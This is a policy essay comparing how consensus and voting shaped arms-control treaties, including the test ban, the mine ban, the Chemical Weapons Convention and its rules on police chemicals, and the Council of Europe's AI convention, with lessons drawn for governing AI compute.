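Negotiators wrote the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that decides by consensus. In August 1996 India blocked the Conference from adopting the text or sending it to the UN General Assembly. India objected that the nuclear powers had not committed to disarm by a fixed date, and that the treaty could not take effect unless India ratified it. Australia then took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3 (India, Bhutan and Libya), with 5 abstentions.

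The Assembly's vote removed India's veto over adoption, but India can still block the treaty from taking effect, because it is one of 44 named states that must all ratify it first. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. The United States and China signed but did not ratify, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty has therefore never entered into force, thirty years after the Assembly voted overwhelmingly for it.

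The treaty has still had some effect. Its organisation runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations, and none of the five older nuclear powers announced another test explosion in the quarter-century after 1996. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. The older powers had other reasons to stop, including the data from their many earlier tests, so the treaty does not fully explain why they stopped.

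UN conferences in New York negotiated the Arms Trade Treaty by consensus, which the United States had made a condition of its support for the talks. The first conference ran out of time in July 2012. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text on the last day of the second, 28 March 2013. Five days later the General Assembly adopted the text by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The same three states voted against it, and China, India and Russia were among those abstaining.

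The Arms Trade Treaty entered into force in December 2014 because it needed only fifty ratifications, which could come from any states. China joined in 2020. The United States signed in 2013 but announced in 2019 that it would not ratify. Russia and India have not joined.

The Arms Trade Treaty covers conventional arms from battle tanks to small arms. Exporting states must consider whether a buyer could use the weapons in serious violations of human rights law as well as humanitarian law, so the treaty applies to some sales to police forces. Because the negotiating mandate was about trade, states did not have to separate war from policing.

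In both cases, the vote allowed the text to pass but hardly changed what it covered, because negotiators had already made their concessions under consensus. The Arms Trade Treaty's lighter duties on ammunition, for example, reflect American objections during the talks, and they stayed in the text even though the United States never joined. Supporters of a strong rule therefore gain more by leaving the consensus forum before drafting begins than by waiting for a veto and then putting the compromise text to a vote.

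The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a more extreme case. In 2016, after a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had failed to reach consensus, the General Assembly voted to convene negotiations on a ban. No nuclear-armed state took part. On 7 July 2017 the conference adopted the treaty by 122 votes to 1, with 1 abstention. It bans developing, testing, possessing, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons. By October 2022 it had 68 parties, none of which owned nuclear weapons. Human Rights Watch counts the absence of the nuclear powers as an advantage because it removed opposition to ambitious provisions, but it also meant that no state in the negotiations had nuclear weapons of its own to give up.

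### A worked comparison of consensus and voting

Suppose nine states are negotiating a rule whose scope can range from 1 to 10. Each state will accept any text up to its own limit, and the limits are 1, 2, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9. Under consensus, the result is 1, the most that the least willing state will accept, and all nine states join. Under two-thirds voting, a text needs six votes. Six states accept a scope of 7 but only four accept 8, so the result is 7. Six states are then willing to join, and three stay outside.

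An entry condition can have much of the same effect. If the organisers admit only states that will accept a scope of at least 6, seven states remain, and even consensus among them produces a scope of 6. Voting adds only one more point. This may be why the Oslo and Dublin conferences never needed a vote.

Whether a scope of 7 with six states is better than a scope of 1 with nine depends on who owns the weapons. Suppose the three outsiders own a share *p* of them, and a treaty's reach is its scope multiplied by the share of weapons it covers. The consensus treaty then has a reach of 1 × 1 = 1. The voted treaty has a reach of 7 × (1 − *p*), which is larger if *p* is below 6/7, or about 86%. On this crude measure, a voted treaty can leave out most of the weapons and still reach further than the consensus treaty, but a ban that none of the owners join has a reach of zero.

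The calculation assumes that each state's limit is fixed, but a government may accept a broad rule only if a hostile neighbour accepts it too. Suppose one state with a limit of 7 and one with a limit of 8 would drop to 1 if the least willing state stayed outside the treaty. The limits would then be 1, 1, 1, 2, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 9. The broadest text that could win six votes would fall from 7 to 2, and most of the benefit of voting would be lost.

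In a large consensus forum, a proposal is easily blocked even when each party is unlikely to object. If each of the CCW's 128 parties independently has a 1% chance of objecting, the chance that nobody objects is 0.99 to the power of 128, or about 28%. Under two-thirds voting, with every party voting, 43 would have to object to block the proposal, which would practically never happen on the same assumptions.

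Real governments do not decide independently. Allies consult each other, and a government that dislikes a text can keep quiet while another takes the blame for blocking it. If all 128 parties always objected as a bloc, with the same 1% risk of objection, consensus would succeed 99% of the time.

The risk of objection also varies between parties. Suppose one party has a 90% chance of objecting and the other 127 never object. Consensus then has a 10% chance, whereas it would have about a 40% chance if all 128 parties independently had the same average risk of 0.7%. The 28% figure shows how the risk of a veto grows with the number of parties that hold one, but it can't predict the fate of a particular treaty, which usually depends on a few governments whose views are already known.

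### Whether a treaty needs the main producers

Human Rights Watch cited the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons in 2022 to argue that governments should negotiate on autonomous weapons outside the CCW. It credited the earlier successes to a common purpose, voting, firm deadlines and wide participation. Common purpose and wide participation conflict, since the organisers of the earlier talks ensured a common purpose by giving a vote only to governments that already shared it.

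Human Rights Watch answered the worry that such a treaty would lack legitimacy by pointing out that 164 states had joined the mine ban, compared with 126 in the CCW at the time. It also estimated that two thirds of the producers and users of cluster munitions had taken part in the Oslo process. It argued that a strong treaty stigmatises a weapon and so changes the behaviour of states that stay outside it as well as its members.

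Critics argue that a ban without the main producers binds the states that matter least. In Brussels in 1997, Australia warned that the mine ban could become a "permanent partial solution". One senior source told Velin that the ban's definition of a mine and loose verification rules would drive away Russia, China and India.

The record on mines supports Human Rights Watch's account of what members did. According to Landmine Monitor, 94 parties have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in total, so many members did have mines to give up. Human Rights Watch found a similar result for cluster munitions. By 2022, members had destroyed 99% of their declared stocks, and the group knew of no use by any member since 2008.

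The United States is the best evidence that the Mine Ban Treaty influenced countries that did not join it. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, notes that for many years the United States did not produce new anti-personnel mines, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and gave more money than any other country to clear them. But it had stopped exporting mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, so some of this restraint came from its own policy. The restraint also proved reversible, as the Biden administration approved mines for Ukraine in late 2024, and in December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy that would let American forces use them without geographical limits.

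Russia has used mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022, and Myanmar's army has increased its use of them in the past two years. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 6,929 deaths and injuries from mines and unexploded ordnance in 2025. About half occurred in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which is a party to the mine ban treaty. The total is a poor measure of the treaty's success because it includes casualties from other explosives and from mines left by earlier fighting, but the treaty seems to have created little stigma against mines in those two countries.

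The recent withdrawals are more worrying for supporters of a ban because these states had accepted it. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025. Finland followed on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February, according to the mine-clearance charity MAG. All five cited the danger from Russia, which had never joined. In October 2026 Finland's armed forces announced plans to buy a million domestically made mines for about €100 million, with production starting in 2028, according to Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) acknowledges that new use and production are undermining the treaty.

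These departures fit the example of the two nervous governments. Finland attended the 1997 conference only as an observer and wanted much longer than four years to destroy its stocks. It joined the treaty later, when war with Russia seemed less likely, and left when war seemed more likely again. Human Rights Watch's *Leaving the landmine ban treaty puts civilians at risk* (2025) argues that the five governments mostly wanted to show determination, and that mines may harm their own citizens more than an invader. That may be so, but the treaty depended on the governments' own judgement.

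The treaty still has 162 parties, since Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined as others left. The five departures are few but important, because these governments expect that they may have to fight. Ukraine cannot withdraw during a war, because the treaty delays any withdrawal until the fighting ends, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other parties rejected this because the treaty has no provision for suspension, but according to ABC News, Landmine Monitor found that Ukraine had been using mines.

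Keeping Russia in the treaty would not necessarily have produced a better result. Russia has been a party to Amended Protocol II since 2005, as have China, India, Pakistan and the United States. Defenders of the CCW want this kind of participation, but the parties had to keep most mines legal to get it. The protocol allows Russia to lay mines on certain conditions, and Russia has laid them across Ukraine. The ban at least removed tens of millions of mines from the arsenals of states that accepted it.

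Countries that joined a ban on autonomous weapons would probably face pressure to leave it sooner than Finland did with the mine ban. Many armies in 1997 could manage without anti-personnel mines, while the leading military powers now expect autonomy to matter in most kinds of fighting. Drafters could require more notice for withdrawal than the mine ban's six months, but a government with a dangerous neighbour might then refuse to join.

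## Chemical weapons and the line between war and policing

The Chemical Weapons Convention was negotiated in a disarmament forum, but it also deals with policing. It allows police to fire tear gas into a crowd but forbids soldiers to fire the same gas at enemy troops. China, India, Russia and the United States, which all stayed out of the mine ban, are parties to the convention and let international inspectors into private factories. A disarmament forum can therefore produce substantial rules for a country's domestic affairs, although in this case the rules constrain chemical companies much more than the police.

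### Weapons defined by purpose

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague runs, defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, permanently harm or temporarily incapacitate people or animals through its action on life processes. Every toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Because it does not depend on a list of banned weapons, it covers even poisons that nobody has invented yet.

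The permitted purposes include industry, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". A riot-control agent, such as tear gas, is a chemical outside the treaty's control lists that quickly irritates or disables people and whose effects wear off soon after exposure ends. Article I separately forbids parties from using these agents "as a method of warfare".

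Some American officials thought this last rule was the only limit on riot-control agents. Chayes, Meselson and Smith replied in *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents* that tear gas incapacitates people temporarily, so it is a toxic chemical and the general purpose criterion also applies to it. They give the example of a stockpile of howitzer shells filled with tear gas. Police have no use for howitzer shells, so these are chemical weapons even if nobody fires them, and the owner must declare and destroy them. The same criterion would allow a police store of gas grenades.

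The test works less well for chemicals stronger than tear gas, because the treaty never defines law enforcement. In *New Technologies and the Loophole in the Convention*, Meselson and Robinson (1994) asked, "Whose law? What law? Enforcement where? By whom?" The only express limit is that police may not use chemicals from Schedule 1, the most tightly controlled list, which includes nerve agents. Governments must declare which riot-control agents they hold, but they don't have to name any other law-enforcement chemicals.

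### What the negotiators disagreed about

Governments negotiating the new treaty disagreed over whether armies could use police chemicals such as tear gas in war. Since Vietnam, the United States and Australia had held that the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans poison gas in war, did not cover these chemicals, and both wanted the new treaty to exempt them altogether. Police use was not in dispute. The draft treaty already allowed "domestic law enforcement and riot control purposes", and *What Policy for Disabling Chemicals?* (1992), an editorial written during the talks, reports no disagreement about that.

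Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, opposed the exemption in testimony printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Ban Negotiation Issues* (1992). He argued that soldiers use tear gas alongside lethal weapons to make them more effective, not as a substitute for them. A military study of Vietnam found that gas had not spared civilians mixed in with the enemy, although supporters had said it would. According to the 1992 editorial, combat use of such gases had preceded every significant outbreak of lethal chemical warfare since the First World War began.

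Michael Krepon, president of the Stimson Center, a think tank, disagreed with Meselson at the same hearing. He saw a 1975 presidential order as proof that limited exceptions could work. The order had confined American forces to a few uses of tear gas, such as controlling rioting prisoners and rescuing downed aircrew. Krepon conceded that the use of lethal gas had sometimes followed the use of tear gas, though not in Vietnam.

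The danger of escalation probably explains much of the line that the negotiators drew. Troops under a gas attack may assume the worst and reply with something deadlier, which demonstrators cannot do. The forum's mandate may have mattered less. A conference on arms between states had little reason to regulate riot police, but if no government wanted to restrict tear gas at home, the same governments would probably have left it alone in another forum too.

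The United States did not get its general exemption. In the final wording, however, "domestic" describes riot control and no longer law enforcement. Meselson and Robinson explain that a minority of states wanted to protect uses of disabling chemicals beyond ordinary police work, and that one state wanted to keep executing prisoners with toxic chemicals. The negotiators had an August 1992 deadline and settled for an ambiguous phrase.

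The Conference on Disarmament concluded the treaty on 3 September 1992 after about 25 years of negotiations, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994). This is a much better result than the CCW's record would suggest for a consensus forum, but negotiators reached consensus by leaving the treaty vague about police use of chemicals.

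The same vagueness affected civil wars, because a government fighting rebels can call them criminals and claim to be enforcing its law. Chayes and colleagues proposed that nothing should count as law enforcement if it would otherwise be a method of warfare. President Clinton told the Senate that the riot-control rule applied in international and internal armed conflict, but not to peacetime uses such as normal peacekeeping (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1994). The Senate still made its consent conditional on keeping the 1975 order (Arms Control Law, *‘Tear-gas’*, 2020), so American forces could still use riot-control agents for some military purposes.

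### The Moscow theatre siege and the 2021 decision

In October 2002, Chechen gunmen took the audience of the Dubrovka theatre in Moscow hostage. Russian special forces filled the building with a gas that acts on the central nervous system to knock everyone out. The gas killed 125 people, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW*.

A chemical that kills on this scale is hard to classify as a riot-control agent, because the effects of such agents must soon wear off. But the treaty permits the use of chemicals for law enforcement as well as riot control, so Russia could argue that the operation was lawful. Russia also had no duty to declare the chemical beforehand.

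The European Court of Human Rights ruled on the siege before the treaty's members reached any decision about such chemicals. In *Case of Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011), it found two violations of the right to life and one non-violation. The Moscow Times (2011) reports that the judges accepted the use of the gas but faulted the planning of the rescue, and awarded the victims about €1.25 million. The court was able to judge how a government had treated its own people, which the OPCW had not managed to do, but its ruling did not restrict the chemical.

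Progress within the OPCW was slow. The 2013 review conference dropped a passage on incapacitating chemicals from its final document, according to the journalist Andrew Williams. In 2015, 23 states asked for further discussion, and by March 2021 a draft decision had 32 sponsors. It had 52 by the time the member states voted on 1 December 2021 (OPCW 2021).

The vote was 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Sixth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021). China, Iran and Russia voted against, and India abstained. The OPCW tries for consensus first, but if that fails, two thirds of the members present and voting can decide a matter of substance, according to FDD (2021), a memo from a Washington think tank. Abstentions do not count, so the sponsors won with 89% of the votes. If they had counted, the sponsors would have had 85 votes out of 128,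 one short of two thirds.

The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) records, without amending the treaty, an understanding that using these chemicals as an aerosol is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". Without the law enforcement exemption, the general purpose criterion applies again. The decision adds that devices specifically designed to release these chemicals are chemical weapons, and that the treaty already forbids using them.

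Governments disagree about whether the decision binds the states that voted against it. The Swiss government's *Understanding regarding the aerosolized use of central nervous system-acting chemicals* (2021) describes it as forbidding police to use these chemicals as aerosols. The Russian Federation's *Questions and Answers Regarding the Proposal to Prohibit the Aerosolised Use* (2021) called law enforcement "a sovereign and strictly internal affair of each State". Russia argued that an understanding needs consensus and that new duties need an amendment, which each state must then ratify. A single negative vote defeats an amendment to this treaty, so Russia's preferred procedure would have given it a veto.

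Russia has a reasonable legal point. The general law of treaties gives weight to a later agreement among the parties about what their treaty means, and ten parties openly rejected this decision. The International Court of Justice could settle the question, but only if both sides agreed to go there. For now, the decision commits the states that supported it and gives them grounds to accuse anyone who repeats what Russia did in 2002. An amendment ratified by Russia would have been stronger, but it was never likely.

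Some of Russia's other objections were less convincing. According to TASS, its envoy complained that the decision did not specify which chemicals it covered and that farming and medicine used about 10,000 of them. But the decision applies only to law enforcement, and the treaty restricts chemicals by purpose so that it does not have to rely on lists. Russia had a stronger case about existing police chemicals. It cited a finding by the OPCW's scientific advisers that only 17 of the 59 chemicals declared as riot-control agents met the treaty's definition, and proposed removing the other 42.

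The 2021 decision closed a small part of the domestic gap, nineteen years after the siege. It does not cover tear gas, and because it applies only to aerosols, it also excludes drugged darts, which some police forces had already used by 1992. Its sponsors seem to have worried mostly about war. The *Condition 10(C) Report*, a US government report on compliance with the treaty, calls the decision partly a direct response to concerns that Iran and Russia were pursuing these chemicals "for offensive purposes". The members restricted police use of chemicals where it threatened the ban on chemical warfare, but did not address the wider question of what police may do to a crowd.

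They could do even this much because the OPCW can decide by vote and the treaty already mentioned law enforcement, which gave the majority a phrase to interpret. The CCW cannot decide by vote, and its draft on autonomous weapons contains no such phrase about police use.

### Two treaties with narrower limits

The 1977 environmental modification convention (ENMOD) leaves its parties less room for interpretation. They agree not to make "military or any other hostile use" of techniques that manipulate natural processes, if the effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe" and the aim is to harm another party. The ICRC's *The ENMOD Convention* (2026) lists possible effects of these techniques, such as hurricanes, tidal waves and changes in climate.

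The negotiators defined the threshold in separate Understandings. *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), treats these as an integral part of the convention. "Widespread" means several hundred square kilometres, and "long-lasting" means months or about a season. Meeting any one of the three conditions is enough. Some states have tried to clarify or remove the threshold, but the ICRC still quotes it unchanged.

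A government could cause a drought in one of its own rebellious provinces without breaking this convention, as long as it did not set out to damage another party. It could also seriously harm a state that had never joined. A majority could perhaps read "severe" more broadly, but it could hardly read "any other State Party" to include a government's own citizens. The parties would have to change the text to cover them.

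The CCW's parties amended the convention in 2001 to cover civil wars but not riots. This followed an existing distinction in humanitarian law, since the Geneva Conventions of 1949 contain minimum rules for civil wars. The amendment binds only the states that accept it. The parties also stated that nothing in the convention affects a government's responsibility to maintain law and order by all legitimate means. Consensus forums can therefore extend rules into a country's internal affairs, but the CCW's parties did so only for fighting that had become a war.

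### Police forces and private plants

"Domestic" activity can mean what a state does to its own population, such as gassing a crowd, or what private companies and individuals do on its territory, such as making the gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention has strong rules on private activity but weak ones on how a state treats its own population. National-security exclusions, like those in the Council of Europe's AI treaty, also mainly concern what a state does to its own population.

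The convention reaches private companies through national law. In Britain, companies, universities and individuals who work with certain toxic chemicals must give the government information and admit OPCW inspectors. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) describes how this works. Officials contact about 350 organisations a year and combine their answers into national declarations for the OPCW. Anyone who makes, possesses or uses Schedule 1 chemicals needs a licence, and 11 organisations received one in 2025. The whole country may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals.

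The duties are lighter for more ordinary chemicals. The last category in the table covers plants that make large amounts of common carbon compounds, usually more than 200 tonnes a year.

| Category | Typical chemicals | UK organisations declaring, 2025 | UK inspections, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Nerve and blister agents | 1 | 1 |
| Schedule 2 | Chemicals with some commercial use | 9 | 0 |
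| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry often makes in bulk | 0 | 0 |
| Other organic chemicals | Common carbon compounds | 66 | 3 |

A fifth inspection went to a government site that stores and destroys old chemical weapons. Inspectors check whether a plant's activities match its declaration, and at one of the three ordinary plants they also took samples. At the 2025 rate, an organisation in the last row could expect an inspection about once every 22 years. Diplomat Magazine gives an older worldwide figure of 241 industry inspections a year and says more than 80 countries have relevant plants.

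Most large chemical producers take part. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists China, India, Russia and the United States among the 72 states that reported on 2025 by the deadline. But 21 of the 90 states that eventually reported relevant activities for 2024 missed the deadline.

The system is weaker against a plant that nobody has declared. Any party can request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspicious site in another member state, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that none has ever taken place. Some governments may have been reluctant to accuse another state, or afraid of being accused in return. States have much more experience of checking declared plants than of searching for hidden ones.

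### What this means for AI developers

The convention is a useful precedent because it shows that arms-control treaties can cover more than governments' own weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, cites the American law and regulations that applied the convention to private industry. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) reviews the OPCW's methods and proposes similar ones for computing power, including usage records from cloud companies, audits of large data centres and challenge inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a comparison between AI chips and the precursor chemicals used in weapons.

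The chemical treaty is a better precedent for declaring and inspecting facilities than for more drastic measures. The 2025 draft treaty would move most AI chips into monitored facilities, and its commentary discusses how the US government could seize private property if it paid compensation. The chemical treaty lets owners keep running ordinary factories. It also required companies to give up very little, since Schedule 1 chemicals have few peaceful uses. The most capable AI models are their developers' main products, so AI companies would have much more reason to resist strict limits.

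Inspectors would also have a harder job. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) points out that they would examine software and computing resources more than physical materials. A laboratory can test a sample for nerve agent, but the same data centre can train a medical model or one for planning cyberattacks, and inspectors could not tell which by counting chips. The test of types and quantities, which catches a howitzer shell full of tear gas, would therefore catch less. An AI treaty would probably have to rely more on fixed thresholds, as the chemical treaty does in its schedules, and could not count on a general purpose criterion to cover activity below them.

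Confidentiality is easier to manage. The OPCW has rules for handling companies' secrets and a standing commission for disputes about them, and an AI inspectorate could adopt something similar. But inspecting an AI training run is more intrusive than checking a chemical plant's production records, because the code may be the company's most valuable asset.

A treaty on this model could require an AI company to declare its data centres, admit inspectors and report large training runs, while leaving police who buy the finished model free to use it to identify demonstrators. Drafters who could not agree on police use might still mention it in the text and let a majority interpret the treaty later. This would be risky, because the wording that the OPCW's members interpreted in 2021 had also provided Russia with a legal defence in 2002.

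## The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, adopted on 17 May 2024, is the first binding treaty on AI. It covers police use of AI to identify demonstrators, because the Council deals with human rights. It leaves out national defence and national security, and it lets each government choose how far to apply its rules to private companies. By late October 2026 it had not entered into force.

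### What the mandate brought in

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, founded in 1949 to uphold human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is separate from the European Union, although all 27 EU countries belong to it. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights, under which the court in Strasbourg judged Russia's handling of the Moscow theatre siege. Governments in this forum are used to discussing how they treat people on their own territory.

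In 2022 the organisation's Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, instructed a new Committee on AI to draft a convention. It had to be based on the organisation's standards on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and be "conducive to innovation". The official explanatory report, Council of Europe (2024), limits the treaty to questions within the organisation's mandate, but that mandate covers much of domestic life. The report's examples of relevant AI uses include welfare benefits, credit, hiring, border control and policing. Negotiators therefore did not have to argue for including policing, as they would have to at the CCW.

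The treaty's duties are general. Governments must apply principles such as human dignity, transparency, accountability, equality and privacy to AI from design to retirement. They must also assess risks to human rights and provide remedies when the use of AI violates them. These duties would apply to an armed police drone over a protest, which the CCW draft does not cover, if the drone used AI as the treaty defines it. That definition comes from the OECD. But the treaty would not forbid the drone. It creates no new human rights, and a government may meet its duties with laws it already has.

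### Who negotiated, and who could watch

The Committee on AI held ten meetings between April 2022 and March 2024. Only the 46 members could vote, but eleven other states took part as observers. Seven were from the Americas (the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina and Uruguay), and the others were Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. China, India and Russia were absent. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws on interviews about the talks, concludes that the United States and the European Commission dominated them. Many members wanted the United States to sign, which gave it more influence than most of the voting states.

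The Commission, which negotiated for the EU, wanted a treaty that would not conflict with the AI Act, the EU's own AI law, then still in draft. In August 2022 it told EU countries to temporarily stop taking part in the Strasbourg talks, according to a Euractiv report cited in Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The Commission received its negotiating mandate in November, and serious negotiations began the following spring.

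This changed who represented the governments. Three civil society critics complain in *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that many delegates were now economic officials who had worked on the AI Act, rather than human rights experts. As in the talks on seeds, it matters which ministry each government sends. A forum's human rights mandate does not guarantee that human rights officials will write the treaty.

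According to the explanatory report, 68 representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers. They could speak at plenary meetings but could not join the drafting group, which admitted only potential parties to the treaty. The United States had asked for this arrangement so that countries' positions would not become public. Statewatch, again relying on Euractiv, reports that the committee took no formal decision on the request but that the secretariat recorded one in the minutes. Officials told Hoxtell that leaks had been complicating the talks and that a smaller group could work faster.

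The drafting group's documents were classified, so campaigners could not consult their members about them. Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic politician who followed the talks for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, was also excluded from the group. Ævarsdóttir (2024) writes in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the final compromises on scope reached the plenary too late for meaningful debate.

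Campaigners did obtain an article on risk and impact assessments. Companies intervened less, because they could see early that the treaty would impose no direct duties on them. Hoxtell notes that their attendance fell sharply after the July 2023 draft. American trade associations still lobbied Secretary of State Antony Blinken against binding rules for the private sector, according to SIIA's *Tech Industry Coalition Urges Blinken to Resist Private Sector Carveouts*.

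### Public authorities and private companies

Article 3 sets the treaty's scope. Its first clause requires each party to apply the treaty to AI activities "undertaken by public authorities, or private actors acting on their behalf". This includes ministries, town councils, and a company that runs software for a prison under contract. Hardly anyone objected to this clause. The first draft, from June 2022, had covered only the public sector, and the United States already regulated its federal agencies' use of AI by executive order.

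The second clause, on all other private activity, was the hardest to settle. The draft of 18 December 2023 still contained three options (Council of Europe, 2023). Option A made no distinction between public and private. Under Option B, the treaty would apply to public authorities, and governments would be asked to "take appropriate steps" about companies. Option C nominally covered everyone, but governments would only have to address the risks from companies "progressively".

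The European Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies by default but let governments opt out. The United States would accept binding rules only for public bodies and their contractors. Congress had not passed a general law on AI, and American negotiators did not want a treaty to set rules before Congress did. The talks stalled in January 2024. The law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reports that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a treaty that covered private companies.

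The drafting group reached a compromise at the end of the negotiations. Each party must "address risks and impacts" from private companies and declare how it will do so. It can apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures", which can be administrative or even voluntary under the explanatory report. The Commission secured the declaration requirement. Governments must also report to the other parties within two years of joining, which Ævarsdóttir regards as compensation for the weaker rule.

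The choice could matter a good deal to someone whose job application a company's AI has rejected. In a country that applies the full obligations, the government must ensure that the applicant has an effective remedy if the system violated their rights. A country that chose other measures might rely on an industry code. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) warns that such uncertainty threatens the treaty's aim of consistent protection, especially since private companies develop and deploy so much AI. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention cannot choose a voluntary code for their chemical companies.

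### National security

Article 3(2) allows a government not to apply the treaty to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", on the understanding that they still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions.

This wording is broader than most of the options in the December draft. Two options protected only "essential" security interests, and another let a government restrict the treaty only where an activity was "necessary" to protect those interests. The adopted text contains neither word, and its "related to" test is much easier to pass than a "necessary" test.

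According to Hoxtell's interviewees, the United States wanted the treaty to cover national security. American officials argued that governments with poor human rights records, such as China's, would then have to accept limits on their security services to join. They also thought democracies should not exempt themselves on security grounds from a standard they hoped to make global.

The EU side kept national security out of the convention. EU countries had insisted on excluding it from the AI Act, and they did not give the Commission a mandate to negotiate on it in Strasbourg. According to an EU recital reproduced by EU Monitor, the legal reason is that the EU's founding treaty leaves national security to each member state alone. Hoxtell's sources are anonymous, and American officials had reason to describe their position favourably, but the EU's own documents support the main point. As Ævarsdóttir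 points out, nothing restricts the Council of Europe's own competence over national security, so the limit came from the mandate of one participant rather than that of the forum.

In return, civil society and the United States got little more than the reference to human rights law. That law still applies. The European Convention on Human Rights requires security measures to be necessary and proportionate, and its court can hear complaints against any of the 46 members. Ævarsdóttir considers this a reason to drop the exclusion, since a government that already has to pass that test loses nothing by accepting it again. The Assembly's legal affairs committee backed a replacement clause with a necessity test, but the ministers adopted the exclusion.

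The explanatory report keeps ordinary police work within the treaty "if and insofar as" national security is not at stake. The treaty therefore covers a police force that scans faces at a demonstration to find a thief. If the government describes the demonstrators as a threat to the state, the treaty may no longer cover the scanning, and the government does not have to tell the other parties that it has used the exclusion. Whereas the chemical weapons treaty gives governments an incentive to label fighting as law enforcement, this exclusion gives them an incentive to label law enforcement as national security.

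### Research and defence

Article 3(3) excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Campaigners wanted the treaty to cover research fully, and some asked for mandatory impact assessments at the design stage. One proposal in the December draft would have expressly included research that formed part of designing or using AI, while another would have left the matter to national law. Most governments feared that detailed rules would hold back innovation. Hoxtell describes the dispute over research as minor compared with those over companies and security.

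The exclusion mostly delays the treaty's effect, because once a system becomes available, its design and development should in principle also comply. But a developer could train and test a very capable model for months before then, and it is unclear whether use by the company's own staff would count as making it available. Anyone basing a framework convention for advanced AI on this text would have to close that gap.

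The forum's mandate did keep defence out of the convention. Article 3(4) excludes "matters relating to national defence", a phrase the drafters took from the Council of Europe's founding Statute, which places such matters outside the organisation's scope. The December draft contained only one proposal on defence, also a complete exclusion, and there is no sign that anyone made concessions to secure it.

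The limit was not absolute. Ævarsdóttir wanted to delete the clause and put defence under the same necessity test as national security. She pointed out that human rights treaties, including the European Convention on Human Rights, can apply to what armed forces do. Negotiators could probably have written a narrower exclusion, but the Statute gave them a reason not to.

In 2023 the Council's own Parliamentary Assembly had named the CCW as the appropriate forum for rules on autonomous weapons. This divides the subject fairly neatly between military use of AI, dealt with in Geneva, and police use, dealt with in Strasbourg. But intelligence and security services' use of AI against people at home in peacetime can fall outside both texts.

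### What non-members cost the treaty

Critics often say that the Council of Europe invited non-members to make the treaty global, then narrowed its scope to secure their participation. The criticism is largely right about private companies. Javadi argues in *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us about global AI* that the United States might have left the talks without the concession on companies, and the threats of January 2024 support that view.

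The United Kingdom, a founding member of the Council of Europe, also took the American side. Germany, France, Spain and several other EU countries preferred a treaty with many signatories to a more ambitious one with few. They had less need for an ambitious treaty because the AI Act would bind companies in the EU whatever the treaty contained. The compromise was worst for people in countries with no such law, including some members of the Council of Europe.

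The June 2022 draft applied only to the public sector, so the negotiators did not start with a treaty that fully covered companies and then cut it back. Many delegations then asked for broader coverage. The chair may have started with the public sector in anticipation of American objections, or simply because it was the easiest part to agree on.

The criticism does not apply to the other exclusions. European governments insisted on the national security exclusion against American wishes, the defence exclusion came from the Council of Europe's Statute, and governments on all sides resisted rules on research. A treaty negotiated by the 46 members alone might well have covered companies by default, but it would probably still have excluded defence and national security.

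### Who has joined

On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database listed 21 signatories to the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The EU signed on behalf of its 27 member states, none of which has signed separately.
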